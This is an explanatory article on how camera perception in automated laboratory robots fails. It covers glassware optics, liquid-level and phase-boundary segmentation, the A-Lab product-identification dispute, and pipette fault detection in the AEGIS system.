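# Camera-guided laboratory robots: how their perception fails and how to protect automated experiments

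## How laboratory robots use cameras

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine what the software tries next. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces the idea to a "robot scientist" called Adam, which by 2009 had proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment. Before Adam, drug companies used robots mainly to run large libraries of compounds through fixed tests.

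Liquid handlers and robot arms do most of the handling. A liquid handler moves pipettes over tubes and plates to transfer measured volumes. A plate is a flat plastic tray with a grid of small wells, often 96 or 384. A robot arm carries things between stations. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, lists the hardware of a 2021 system that tuned an enzyme test: a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate washer and a reader that measures fluorescence in each well. As is common, the list includes no camera.

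### Why most laboratory automation runs open-loop

In open-loop control, a machine moves through programmed positions without checking the outcome. A pipetting step is a list of instructions: move above well A1, go down so many millimetres, draw up 50 microlitres, move to well B3, dispense. Sensors in the motors confirm that the pipette reached each programmed position, but they don't detect whether A1 held any liquid or whether the right plate was underneath.

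Engineers accept this because they can make the room match the program. Plates have standard outer dimensions, fixtures hold them in place, and a technician teaches the arm each pick-up point once. The arm then works quickly and repeatably, and anyone can audit the program line by line. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* sorts laboratories into six levels of autonomy. At Level 1, a person programs a single protocol and debugs it after moving it onto the robots. The equipment must then be able to run the whole protocol unmonitored.

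The weakness shows when the physical setup doesn't match what the program assumes. Suppose someone loads a 384-well plate back to front. The liquid handler fills every well with the correct volume, the reader measures every well, and the data file is complete. But the well that the software records as A1 is actually P24, at the opposite corner, and every other well is mislabeled in the same way, so each result is matched to the wrong recipe. This is a silent failure, an error that neither stops the run nor sets off an alarm. It does more damage in a self-driving laboratory, because the software uses the mismatched results to plan the next round of experiments.

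A camera provides evidence of what happened that does not depend on the command the robot received. For example, a photograph taken before the first transfer could show that the plate's marked corner is on the wrong side. The photograph helps only if software analyzes it and the result triggers a response, such as stopping the robot, repeating the step or alerting a person.

### Observing, verifying and steering

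Laboratory robots can use cameras to observe materials, verify actions, and steer movements. Adding water to a vial until a powder dissolves can involve all three. *Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm at the University of Toronto that does this task. It pours a little water onto the solid, stirs, estimates from a camera image how cloudy the liquid is, and repeats until everything has dissolved. One test takes about 26 minutes.

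The robot first uses its camera to steer the arm so that the water is over the mouth of the vial. Software must turn an image into a position, or directly into a movement, that is accurate to within the width of the opening. A mistake can spill water on the bench or drive the gripper into the glass.

After the pour, the system checks whether the water reached the vial. Software can compare the liquid level before and after to give a yes-or-no answer. Other instruments can help with this check too. Organa's robot uses a scale to measure how much it pours, and glare doesn't affect a scale.

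The software then estimates the material's cloudiness (turbidity) to decide when the experiment ends, so an error in the estimate can produce a wrong result that looks plausible. In a hypothetical example, 10 g of powder needs exactly 25 g of water to dissolve, a solubility of 40 g per 100 g of water, and the robot adds 2.5 g of water at a time. If the software mistakes a reflection on the glass for undissolved powder, the robot pours once more and the software records a solubility of 36.4 g per 100 g, which is 9% too low. If a few undissolved grains are out of view and the robot stops one pour early, the software records 44.4 g per 100 g, which is 11% too high.

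The solubilities that Darvish and colleagues measured differed from published values by 7.2% for table salt, 11.2% for sugar and 12.3% for alum. They attribute most of the error to pouring, because the scale and the motor responded late and had limited resolution. This explanation is plausible, but three substances and a handful of runs are too few to show how often the turbidity estimate itself is wrong.

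### The software behind the camera

Object detection software finds objects in an image, such as vials, beakers and pipette tips, and draws a labelled box around each one. Segmentation software labels each pixel with what it shows, such as liquid, solid, foam or glass. A box is enough to locate a vial roughly for a robot arm, but judging whether powder remains at the bottom requires something closer to segmentation. Glassware and clear liquids are hard for both methods because they have little texture and reflect or bend light from their surroundings.

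A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images in text. A chemist can ask it whether a powder has dissolved without first training a dedicated detector. Its answers may still depend heavily on what people tell it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, includes a trial in which an OpenAI language model guided a DNA assembly on a liquid handler. A human assistant took live webcam photographs of the machine's deck, but also told the model which wells held reagents and DNA, and at what concentrations. The model then calculated the transfer volumes. The photographs could hardly have provided the same information, since wells of clear liquid look much alike.

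A visual monitor is software that watches an experiment through a camera and reports its state or a fault, but does not itself move the robot. Its performance is described by recall, the share of real faults it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real faults.

Organa's user study provides a worked example of recall and precision, though its system checked for errors by comparing electrochemical measurements with expected values and used no camera. The system flagged 7 of the 8 experiments in which the team had planted errors, a recall of 87.5%. It also raised 3 false alarms in 40 experiments without planted errors, so 7 of its 10 alarms were correct, a precision of 70%.

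The precision figure applies only to a test in which one experiment in six was faulty. If one run in a hundred were faulty, and the system's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, a thousand runs would contain 10 faults and 990 good runs. The system would catch about 9 of the faults and wrongly flag about 74 of the good runs. Only about one alarm in ten would be real, and operators might well start to ignore the alarms. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing how common faults were in the test that produced it.

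Even a fair test's results may no longer hold if the laboratory changes afterwards. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. For example, a monitor trained on images of clear vials under white ceiling lights may have different recall when the vials are amber or lit by afternoon sun.

### Modular pipelines and end-to-end control

When a camera steers a movement, engineers can connect image and motor in two ways. One is a modular pipeline, which divides the work into stages such as detecting the object, estimating its position and orientation (its pose), planning a path and moving. Organa works this way in its electrochemistry experiment. The arm goes to a viewing position, and the perception software detects the objects and estimates their poses in about 20 seconds. The system then prompts the user to say what each object is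 for, which matters because the bench holds three beakers, one for washing, one for the experiment and one for measuring acidity. After the user answers, the software produces a plan and carries it out.

Each stage passes the next an output that a person can inspect. The detector's boxes are drawn on the photograph, so a beaker without a box is obvious. The pose is a set of coordinates that someone can check with a ruler. The plan is a list of steps, and an engineer can simulate the path before the arm moves. If the robot misses the vial, these records usually show which stage failed.

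In a modular system, an error in one module can make the whole system fail. If the pose estimate is 15 mm off, the arm goes to the wrong place even if the planner and the arm work perfectly. Organa also cannot replan while it is working, so if someone nudges a beaker after the first scan, the arm goes to the beaker's old position. Planning took about one minute for a sequence of single actions and about three minutes for a schedule with parallel actions, which is too slow to correct a movement halfway through.

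In end-to-end control, a single learned policy turns camera images into motor commands, with no separately checked estimate of where things are. A learned policy is a neural network trained, on demonstrations or by trial and error, to turn observations into robot movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which extend a VLM to output movements from images and an instruction such as "pour water into the vial". End-to-end control is appealing because it is flexible. Darvish and colleagues themselves suggest that a robot with one large model for perception and manipulation could work without some of the specialised algorithms that each new experiment now requires. A policy that takes in a new image every fraction of a second can also adjust when a beaker has moved.

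A neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands is hard to inspect. A person can check its inputs and the results, including the commanded movement, the forces on the arm and the state of the vial afterwards, but the network does not report a position for the vial that could be compared with a measurement. It may represent that position somewhere in its internal values, but nobody designed those values to be read. An engineer can still add ordinary software that rejects commands that are too fast or that would take the arm outside a permitted zone. That software can keep the arm away from a person's face, but it cannot detect that the arm is pouring into the wrong beaker.

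Both designs need a fallback controller for when the camera's evidence is poor. This is a simpler, rule-based controller that takes over when a monitor or a person flags the learned policy as unreliable. Its usual task is to bring the system to a safe state, in which people can leave the equipment and chemicals without further action. Stopping the arm is enough when the robot is handling salt and water, but it may not be for a reaction that gives off heat, because the reaction continues after the robot stops.

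### How far automation had come by late 2026

*A mobile robotic chemist*, published by Burger and colleagues in 2020, described a robot that moves around a laboratory. In 2024, Dai and colleagues presented a platform of mobile robots that, according to a later group, could do simple organic chemistry with predefined procedures. Darvish and colleagues note that early systems of this type worked in structured laboratories, where the position of every object was known beforehand.

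Two larger projects show what automation could do by late 2026, though neither project's primary paper describes using a camera for any of the work. The first is AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that search the literature, choose reagents, write the control code and schedule the machines. The system represents each instrument to the agents as a short list of functions; a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one for setting the temperature and one for starting. In the longest demonstration, the system wrote data into DNA and read it back, using 25 instruments and 9,365 steps over 162.9 hours. People intervened only to refill reagents. The work appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026.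 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports that the published version involved 11,382 machine operations and that people still restock the laboratory and maintain its equipment.

Wu and colleagues use micrometre-precision positioning hardware and software that tracks which instruments are busy, instead of vision. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* lists the same methods for the published version, along with checks on the programs. This is open-loop automation done very well. In one test, an agent wrote code that left out a reagent transfer, so the thermal cyclers and fluorescence readers would have run on empty wells. The agent found the omission by comparing its code with the instrument descriptions. If it had missed the omission, the first sign of trouble would probably have been the final fluorescence reading.

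The second project is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 design the mixtures and Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston test them. The laboratory consists of carts, each with one instrument and a robot arm. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes the machines as standing behind glass with a track running between them. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, and the best reduced the cost of the test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. "Autonomous" in the title refers mostly to the choice of experiments, since Ginkgo's staff wrote every machine protocol, prepared and loaded the reagents, and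 monitored the equipment remotely.

Smith and colleagues measured their results with fluorescence plate readers. They also took a reading before incubation, which confirmed that the cell extract had gone into the wells. A plate reader is probably better than a camera for this check because it measures every well in the same way and room lighting has little effect on it.

A camera would not have prevented the project's most instructive mistake either. GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the machines carried out the faulty recipe, producing a plate whose wells contained only glucose and ribose. The wells made no protein, but in a photograph they would have looked like ordinary wells with liquid in them.

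Images might also have helped at other points. In the first round, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%, and Ginkgo's staff tested stock solutions by hand for solids coming out of solution and for poor dispensing. After they changed several stocks, the typical variation fell to 17%. AutoDNA's most common error was a missing letter in the DNA, which Wu and colleagues suspect comes from magnetic beads clumping together. A camera can record such clumps and solids, provided they are large enough and the software can tell them from glare, bubbles and scratches on the plastic.

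## Reading liquids, solids and products from images

Most errors in reading a vessel by camera occur because glass and most solvents are transparent. They don't block the light from behind them as an opaque object does, so they show up in a photograph only where they bend or reflect light.

### Why clear liquids in glass are hard to see

A material's refractive index measures how much it slows light. The index is 1.00 for air, 1.33 for water and about 1.47 for the borosilicate glass of most laboratory vessels, and light bends where the index changes. A round vial full of water therefore acts as a lens. It magnifies its contents horizontally and can flip the background left to right, so the edge of a shelf behind the bench may appear as a line inside the liquid. The liquid's surface also curves up at the wall, forming a meniscus that appears as a dark or bright band.

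Each boundary also reflects some light. For light that arrives head-on, the reflected share is ((n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂))², where n₁ and n₂ are the two indices. Air against water gives about 2%, which is enough to make the surface visible. Water against ethyl acetate, a common pair for extractions, gives only about 0.02%, because ethyl acetate has an index of 1.37. The boundary between the two liquids therefore reflects a hundredth as much light as the surface above it, and is hard to see if both are colourless. A colourless crystal disappears for the same reason if its index is close to the solvent's, so a solution can look clear in a photograph while it still contains solid. The outer wall of the vial reflects nearly 4% of the light from each ceiling lamp, so the brightest line in the image is often a reflection from the vial rather than from its contents.

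Depth cameras also have trouble with glass. Many project infrared light and calculate distance from how the projected pattern shifts between two lenses, or from how long the light takes to return. Much of the light passes through glass and reflects off the wall behind it, so the camera reports the distance to the wall. Where the glass reflects the light away from the lens, the depth image has missing values. Software can easily detect these, but not the false distances, which look like any other reading.

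### What one pixel is worth

A vial with an inner diameter of 25 mm has a cross-section of π × 12.5², or 491 mm². If the vial is photographed from the side at 0.2 mm per pixel and the software places the liquid level one pixel too high, it overstates the volume by 491 × 0.2 = 98 mm³, about 0.1 mL.

That hardly matters to someone checking that 10 mL arrived. For an addition of 1 mL, a one-pixel error in each of the two readings, before and after, can add up to 0.2 mL, or 20%. A transfer of 50 microlitres raises the level by 0.1 mm, half a pixel, and a camera set up like this cannot reliably confirm it. (Watching the pipette tip is a different task, with different geometry.)

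The figure of 0.2 mm per pixel is also optimistic for many systems. A 1080p camera achieves it with a view 38 cm wide, but segmentation networks often shrink the frame before processing it. If the same view is only 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.6 mm and a one-pixel error changes the volume estimate by 0.3 mL.

The meniscus can cause a larger error than the image's limited pixel resolution. If water stands 2 mm higher at the wall than in the middle, software that follows the upper edge reports about 1 mL more than software that follows the lower one. This error largely cancels when the software follows the same edge before and after an addition, so there is good reason to trust differences between readings more than absolute volumes. A narrower vessel also reduces volume errors, since 0.2 mm of height in a neck 12 mm across holds only 0.02 mL.

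### From image to decision

A visual monitor usually finds the vessel, segments its contents, turns the labelled pixels into a number, smooths that number over time and compares it with a threshold. *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, with a camera on a stand and a laptop inside the fume hood. One demonstration uses a separatory funnel, a tapering glass vessel in which two liquids settle into layers.

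Finding the vessel first limits the search for a liquid level to that vessel. Once the system has located a funnel, for example, it won't pick up the level in a half-full bottle on the shelf behind it. However, the system can't take a reading if it misses the vessel, and if it chooses the wrong one, it will report the wrong liquid's level even though the measurement itself is good.

The software segments the phases inside the vessel, or the boundaries between them, and extracts the quantity the experiment needs. Level is the height of the boundary between liquid and air. Colour can be measured as the average over the liquid's pixels, preferably compared with a white patch in the same frame. Turbidity can be measured as the contrast a printed pattern loses when seen through the liquid. For the funnel, Li and colleagues use the vertical distance from the liquid's top surface to the boundary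 between the two layers.

Readings from single frames are noisy, so the next step is to smooth them. Li and colleagues' software processes about 14 frames per second on a mid-range graphics card. A running median over 15 frames would delay the signal by about half a second and tolerate up to seven bad readings. It would not correct for a reflection that stays in the same place for an hour, because every frame would contain the same error.

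A threshold determines when the system acts on the measurement. As droplets merge in the funnel, the boundary between the layers rises towards the surface and then stops. In the demonstration, a long separation compressed into a 7-second clip, the curve of the boundary's height goes flat at about 5 seconds, and the software's end point agrees well with human judgement. A flat curve alone is weak evidence that separation is complete, because a stubborn emulsion that has stopped separating or a frozen video feed also produces one. A safer rule would also require that no cloudy band remains between the layers and that the frames' time stamps keep advancing.

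The other demonstration tracks the area of solid in a sodium acetate solution that crystallizes after someone adds a seed crystal. The area rises, with small dips where crystals move or catch the light, then jumps at about 6.6 seconds. Li and colleagues trace the jump to an edit in the video. They recommend smoothing such curves and reading them alongside the camera's own records. The records matter more here because a median filter removes a brief spike but not a lasting step. In a live run, a knocked camera could produce the same step. The two short clips, at least one of them edited, show that the system can work from image capture to decision, but they can't give an error rate.

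### From Vector-LabPics to HeinSight 4.0

Neural networks learn to segment glassware from labelled photographs, which were scarce for years. In 2020, Eppel and colleagues published the Vector-LabPics dataset, with outlines of vessels and of the liquids, solids, foams, suspensions and powders inside them. Li and colleagues count 2,187 images in it, while Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*, give 7,900, probably for a later release. Li and colleagues criticize the dataset's simple backgrounds and coarse distinctions between types of glassware. The LCDTC dataset has 5,916 images but covers only containers and liquid levels, so a model trained on it learns nothing about boundaries between two liquids.

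The HeinSight systems use such models. According to Chemistry World, Jason Hein's group at the University of British Columbia developed the second version with Pfizer. It handles workup, the steps that separate and purify a product after a reaction. Chemistry World's *Computer vision accelerates self-driving reaction workups from being automated to autonomous* lists distillation to exchange solvents, crystallization, mixing of solids with liquids, and extraction. *Keeping an “eye” on the experiment* (2024), by El-Khawaldeh and colleagues, describes one model that tracks liquid level, homogeneity, turbidity, solids, residue and colour together. Tracking several signals lets users check one against another. If the liquid level drops during a distillation while the colour stays the same, one of the two readings is worth checking. Li and colleagues note that users typically configure HeinSight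 2.0 around a fixed vessel, which limits its use with other glassware and viewing angles.

The preprint *Closed-Loop* (2025) presents HeinSight 4.0, which detects equipment such as reactors and vials, classifies the contents as solid, liquid or air, and measures turbidity and colour in each frame. It uses these results to infer states such as "dissolved" or "separated", and written rules then determine whether to stir, heat or add more. The developers used it to screen solubilities and to adjust melt spray congealing, in which a molten drug mixture solidifies as droplets. They also ran it at two institutions with different robots.

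Written rules are easy to audit, but they depend on the state the vision software reports, and the consequences of an error depend on the robot's next action. *You Only Put Your Nanoparticle* describes a nanoparticle-washing system whose software must recognize incomplete settling. If it doesn't and the robot removes the liquid, part of the product goes into the waste.

### How well software finds phase boundaries

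Li and colleagues trained and tested their model on CTG 2.0, a new dataset of 3,668 images from laboratories, an earlier dataset and online videos. It covers 23 kinds of vessel and labels the boundaries between gases, liquids and solids. They held back 729 images for testing.

The scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the software's region and the labelled region, divided by the total area the two cover. A lenient score accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.5. A strict score averages over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The model's average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole range of recall, was 84.4% on the lenient score and 58.4% on the strict one. YOLO11m, the unmodified network the team started from, reached 78.0% and 49.7%.

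The strict score is the better guide for measurement. If a liquid surface appears as a band 10 pixels tall and the software draws it 3 pixels too low, the two bands share 7 pixels of height and together cover 13. Their IoU is 0.54, which counts as a success under the lenient score. In the 25 mm vial at 0.2 mm per pixel, this error puts the volume reading off by 0.3 mL.

The model also missed far more boundaries than it falsely detected, with a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 74.5%. (Recall here means the share of labelled boundaries that the model found, not the share of faults.) Recall was lowest for the most common boundary, between liquid and air, at 66.7%, so the model missed one in three of these surfaces in still images. Video gives the model more chances to detect a surface, but a highlight that covers the surface in one frame usually covers it in the next.

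Results for the liquid–air boundary varied widely with the vessel. Li and colleagues scored these separately and counted a boundary only if the model had also recognized the vessel:

| Vessel | Liquid surfaces in the test | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Round-bottom flask | 50 | 71.5% |
| Conical flask | 73 | 65.2% |
| Beaker | 130 | 59.2% |
| Separatory funnel | 37 | 49.7% |
| Test tube | 86 | 49.3% |
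| Volumetric flask | 204 | 26.6% |

The model did worst on volumetric flasks. It found 64% of the surfaces in them, and only about a quarter of the surfaces it reported were correct. A shortage of pictures is an unlikely explanation, because these flasks supplied the most test examples. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the flask's narrow neck and sloping shoulder, which concentrate reflections and confine the surface to a few pixels. Chemists rely on the same narrow neck for accurate volumes, since a small error in height there causes only a tiny error in volume.

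The model scored well on boundaries between two liquids, reaching 89.8% on the lenient measure, but that average comes from 95 examples, and fully transparent pairs are rare in the data. When the liquids differ in colour, the model draws a complete boundary. When the colours are similar, it usually finds the boundary but places it less precisely. When both liquids are clear, it often reports fragments or nothing. Li and colleagues call this task "close to ill-posed" for a single ordinary camera, meaning that the image may not contain enough information for any software to find the boundary. If so, better training would help little. Li and colleagues suggest backlighting, polarizing filters, several views, tracking over time or a different sensor. For instance, a conductivity probe in the drain line can distinguish salt water from most organic solvents.

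The model's best results, 98.7% precision and 98.3% recall, are for sorting liquids into coloured and colourless. Its training labels came from simple pixel statistics rather than from a chemist, so the scores may partly reflect how well the model reproduces that calculation.

### Estimating how much a vessel holds

To pour from a bottle, a robot needs to know the volume of liquid, which software can't calculate from the level alone unless it knows the bottle's shape. Schober and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark and Novo Nordisk, estimated the volume from a single colour photograph. One network segments the vessel and the liquid and predicts a depth map, and a second converts the result to millilitres. Their camera had a depth sensor, but the method predicts depth from the colour image.

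The training set contains 5,451 photographs of twelve common containers holding 3 to 600 mL of liquid. The volume in each photograph was measured by weighing, to within about 0.5 mL. Every photograph was taken from above so that the liquid's surface was visible. Segmentation of the liquid was better in glass (IoU 91.3%) than in plastic (84.3%). This difference matters for cell culture, which mostly uses plastic flasks.

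On test images, the root-mean-square error was 53.9 mL when the volume network received only the segmented outlines, 37.9 mL with depth maps, and 17.8 mL with both depth maps and the vessel's total capacity. Schober and colleagues continued with the version without the capacity input because it can handle unfamiliar vessels. For most laboratories that looks like the wrong choice, since the inventory usually records which bottle stands where, and a barcode could have supplied the capacity and halved the error.

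The full system then combined the volume estimate with a pouring movement chosen from thousands of simulations. The robot poured twenty times for each target:

| Target | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 21.4 mL | 39.6 mL |
| 50 mL | 26.2 mL | 44.8 mL |

Schober and colleagues conclude that the setup is unsuitable for precise experiments because the errors in estimating and pouring add up. Yet the same robot completed the cell-culture routine for changing the growth medium ten times out of ten, and the routine for splitting a culture into new flasks nine times out of ten. These completion rates measure only whether the robot reached the end of the sequence, not how accurately it poured. A 30 mL pour could be off by more than 30 mL, and an unattended run would still record it as done.

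### Identifying a product: the A-Lab dispute

Many experiments end by identifying the product. The best-documented dispute about automating this step concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

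The A-Lab identified its products from X-ray diffraction patterns, which are graphs of how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at each angle. Glare and refraction don't affect these patterns as they do camera images, but the case is still relevant to cameras because the software performs a similar task. It matches an ambiguous signal against a list of candidates and passes the answer to a program that chooses the next experiment.

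*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (the article's title after a correction) describes how the A-Lab identifies its products from a measured pattern. A neural network proposes which crystalline compounds are present. The software runs the network in 100 versions, each with half its connections switched off at random, and uses the share of versions that agree as its confidence. Another program then performs Rietveld refinement. It calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts the mixture until the calculated curve fits the measured one. The fit gives each compound's share by weight. If the target's share is above 50%, the A-Lab counts the synthesis as a success. Otherwise it tries another recipe, if any remain.

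Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products that they counted as claimed successes with a majority of the target, they found problems in 35. In 18, the calculated curve fitted the data very poorly. In 8, the structure used for the fit differed from the predicted one, and 3 were correctly identified but already known. The most common problem, in 24, was that the patterns gave no evidence of the predicted ordering of the atoms. Two metals in a crystal can alternate regularly or share the same positions at random, and the A-Lab's targets were often ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

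Sometimes the X-ray data were good enough to reject the target. An ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. Another compound contains tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost equally, so its ordered and disordered forms give nearly identical patterns. No software could distinguish them using the pattern alone. A camera has the same problem with two clear liquids whose refractive indices are nearly equal.

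Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples" while insisting that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also supplied further data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. That evidence can't settle the main objection, because the ordered and disordered forms have the same ingredients.

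In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40, and found the other 4 inconclusive from diffraction alone. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The count is now 36 of 57, or 63%. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

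The correction answers part of the critique. It supports the claim that the software usually recognized the main product, though one in ten of the reported successes remains unproven. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it yields either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. That definition is defensible for a laboratory that wants to make a particular composition, but meeting it doesn't show that the predicted ordered crystals exist, which is what Leeman and colleagues had disputed. Leeman and colleagues' analysis is also limited, because they worked from curves traced from published figures, and they do not call their fits definitive.

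da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands*, treat the episode as a case for keeping people involved in interpretation. That is fair, but a person who sees only the software's answer and its confidence has little to go on. The useful safeguard is more specific: software should also test whether known alternatives explain the data equally well, and report "undecided" when they do. The same applies to a camera. A program that has to label every pixel as solid, liquid or air has no right answer for a gel, and it will still give one.

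### How one misreading changes the next experiment

Suppose a self-driving laboratory compares two reaction conditions and measures the yield of each three times. Condition A has a true yield of 60%, but the software fails to detect the product in one measurement and records zero, which lowers the average to 40%. Condition B has a true yield of 50%, and all three readings are correct. The software chooses B, although A's true yield is 10 percentage points higher.

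More experiments may not correct this. A would need four further readings of 60 before its average passed 50, and a program that always picks the condition with the best average won't measure A again. Many programs reserve some runs for uncertain conditions, but they often assume that similar conditions give similar yields, so the false zero can also lower their estimates for conditions close to A.

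False high readings tend to be corrected sooner than false low ones, because the software takes more measurements of conditions that appear to have high yields. If a condition with a true yield of 30% gives readings of 30, 30 and 100, its average is 53 and the software favours it. The next correct reading brings the average down to 47.5, below B. Even a monitor that gives false zeros in only 5% of readings will, if the errors are independent, give at least one for about 14 of every 100 conditions measured three times.

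Better data handling can limit the damage from a single unreadable image. If three replicates are recorded as 60, 60 and 0 because the camera couldn't read the third, the median is still 60. The average is also 60 if the software records the unreadable image as missing instead of as zero. A rule that repeats any measurement whose replicates differ by more than, say, 20 points would catch the error too. None of these methods works when the fault is systematic. If the product of condition A is always a thin, clear layer that the camera can't detect, all three replicates will read 0, and only a different kind of measurement will reveal the mistake.

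The A-Lab's rules make some misreadings harder to undo. The laboratory stops working on a target once the reading passes 50%, so a false success is final unless somebody checks it later. It also stores observed reactions and uses them to skip experiments whose outcome it can infer, which can cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. If the software wrongly identifies a recipe's intermediate products as a set that has already failed, the A-Lab won't heat that recipe further, even if the next temperature would have produced the target.

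## Checking liquid transfers and placements during a run

A liquid handler's log records completed commands. An entry for dispensing 50 microlitres into well B3 shows that the plunger moved the right distance, but on most low-cost machines it doesn't show that any liquid left the tip. A camera can show whether liquid was dispensed if it has a clear view at the right moment.

### Faults missing from the log

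| Fault | What a camera can see | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | A bare shaft | After the robot picks up a tip |
| No aspiration | An empty tip | On the way from source to destination |
| Air bubble | A gap or bright-edged circle in the liquid | After drawing up |
| Partial dispense | A column of liquid still in the tip | After dispensing |
| Residual droplet | A bead hanging from the tip | Before the next well |
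| Misplaced plate | An edge out of line with the holder | Before the first transfer |

To catch a missed aspiration by looking at the tip, the camera has to check it before the robot dispenses. Afterward, a tip that never held liquid looks the same as one that emptied normally.

A misplaced plate can do the most damage because one error affects many wells. *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision*, the drug-discovery company Recursion's account of its own work, describes a machine that uses sound to transfer tiny volumes of liquid between plates. If the plates are even a millimetre out of line, the liquid misses the wells. The machine keeps running, and scientists find out a week later that 20–30% of the wells are unusable. Plates are misaligned about 5% of the time, and each holds about 1,500 experiments. Recursion's engineers mounted a camera with masking tape and trained software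 to spot crooked plates and missing vial caps, but the account gives no detection rates.

Expensive liquid handlers measure the pressure in each pipette channel, which can reveal a failed transfer without a camera. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost machine common in academic laboratories, has no pressure sensor. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) added a webcam and a laptop to an OT-2.

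Earlier detectors covered fewer faults. Setty and colleagues describe an OT-2 system by Khan and colleagues (2025) that detects tips and liquid volumes but not bubbles. In *Detection of Liquid Retention on Pipette Tips in High-Throughput Liquid Handling Workstations*, Yin, Lei and Tao (2024) modified YOLOv8, a standard detection network, to find liquid clinging to tips in front of cluttered racks. Their changes raised precision by 1.7%. They trained and tested on their own dataset, so this small gain may not carry over to another laboratory's racks.

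### How AEGIS scores a transfer

AEGIS checks the program before the run and monitors the pipette during it. In the first check, a language model checks the code against 22 written rules to find mistakes that no camera would recognize as mistakes, such as a tip that touches a DNA sample and then a control well that must stay free of DNA. It caught all 13 errors that the team planted and also found a real tip-reuse error in two tutorial programs that the team had assumed were correct.

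During the run, the webcam records one frame per second against a black cardboard panel. AEGIS keeps four frames per well, taken while the pipette draws up liquid, in transit, while it dispenses and just after. It selects them using the times the robot completed each command. The robot's clock and the computer's typically differed by about 25 seconds, so the software measures the difference at the start of each run and corrects for it to avoid analyzing the wrong moments.

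A small detection network then finds the tip in each frame. Setty and colleagues trained it on 69 hand-labelled frames. The software crops each frame to the tip, converts the crop to greyscale and resizes it to 48 × 48 pixels. The four crops give 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 brightness values for each well.

AEGIS measures how unusual those values are with principal-component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways, or components, in which a set of examples varies. Among normal transfers, one component might be a slight sideways shift of the tip, and another a brighter background. The software describes each new well as the average normal well plus a mixture of 15 components, then rebuilds the images from that description. The score is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original values x and the rebuilt values x̂. Normal wells are easy to rebuild, but a column of dye left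 in the tip usually raises the score because no mixture of normal variations reproduces it.

The components come only from normal wells, 26 in the full set. Training only on normal runs is convenient because a working laboratory produces normal transfers all day, whereas someone has to stage most faults. The method can also flag faults nobody anticipated. But it responds to any unfamiliar image, including one with harmless new lighting, and its score doesn't identify the fault.

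With so few examples, the threshold depends heavily on the number of components. PCA with 25 components can reproduce 26 training wells exactly, leaving no error from which to set a threshold. Setty and colleagues found that the threshold shrank about a trillionfold between 15 and 25 components. They also tried autoencoders, neural networks that compress and rebuild images, but with so little data these reproduced faulty wells as accurately as normal ones.

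### Calibration on the first six wells

Scores vary between days even on the same hardware. The calibration wells averaged about 0.014 on one day and about 0.028 on another. Setty and colleagues attribute the difference to lighting, camera settings and other conditions in the room. A fixed threshold of 0.02 would have passed a typical normal well on the first day and flagged it on the second.

AEGIS therefore sets a new range for each run from the run's first six wells, which should contain standards or controls. It calculates the median of these wells' scores and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the scores from that median. Later wells pass without further checks if their scores are within 0.7 MADs of the median.

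Suppose the six calibration wells score 0.012, 0.013, 0.014, 0.014, 0.016 and 0.018. The median is 0.014 and the MAD is 0.0015, so the accepted range is 0.01295 to 0.01505. One bad calibration well would barely change this range, but several could change it substantially. The range is also so narrow that three of the six wells fall outside it. At least half normally will, because the range extends less than one MAD either side of the median.

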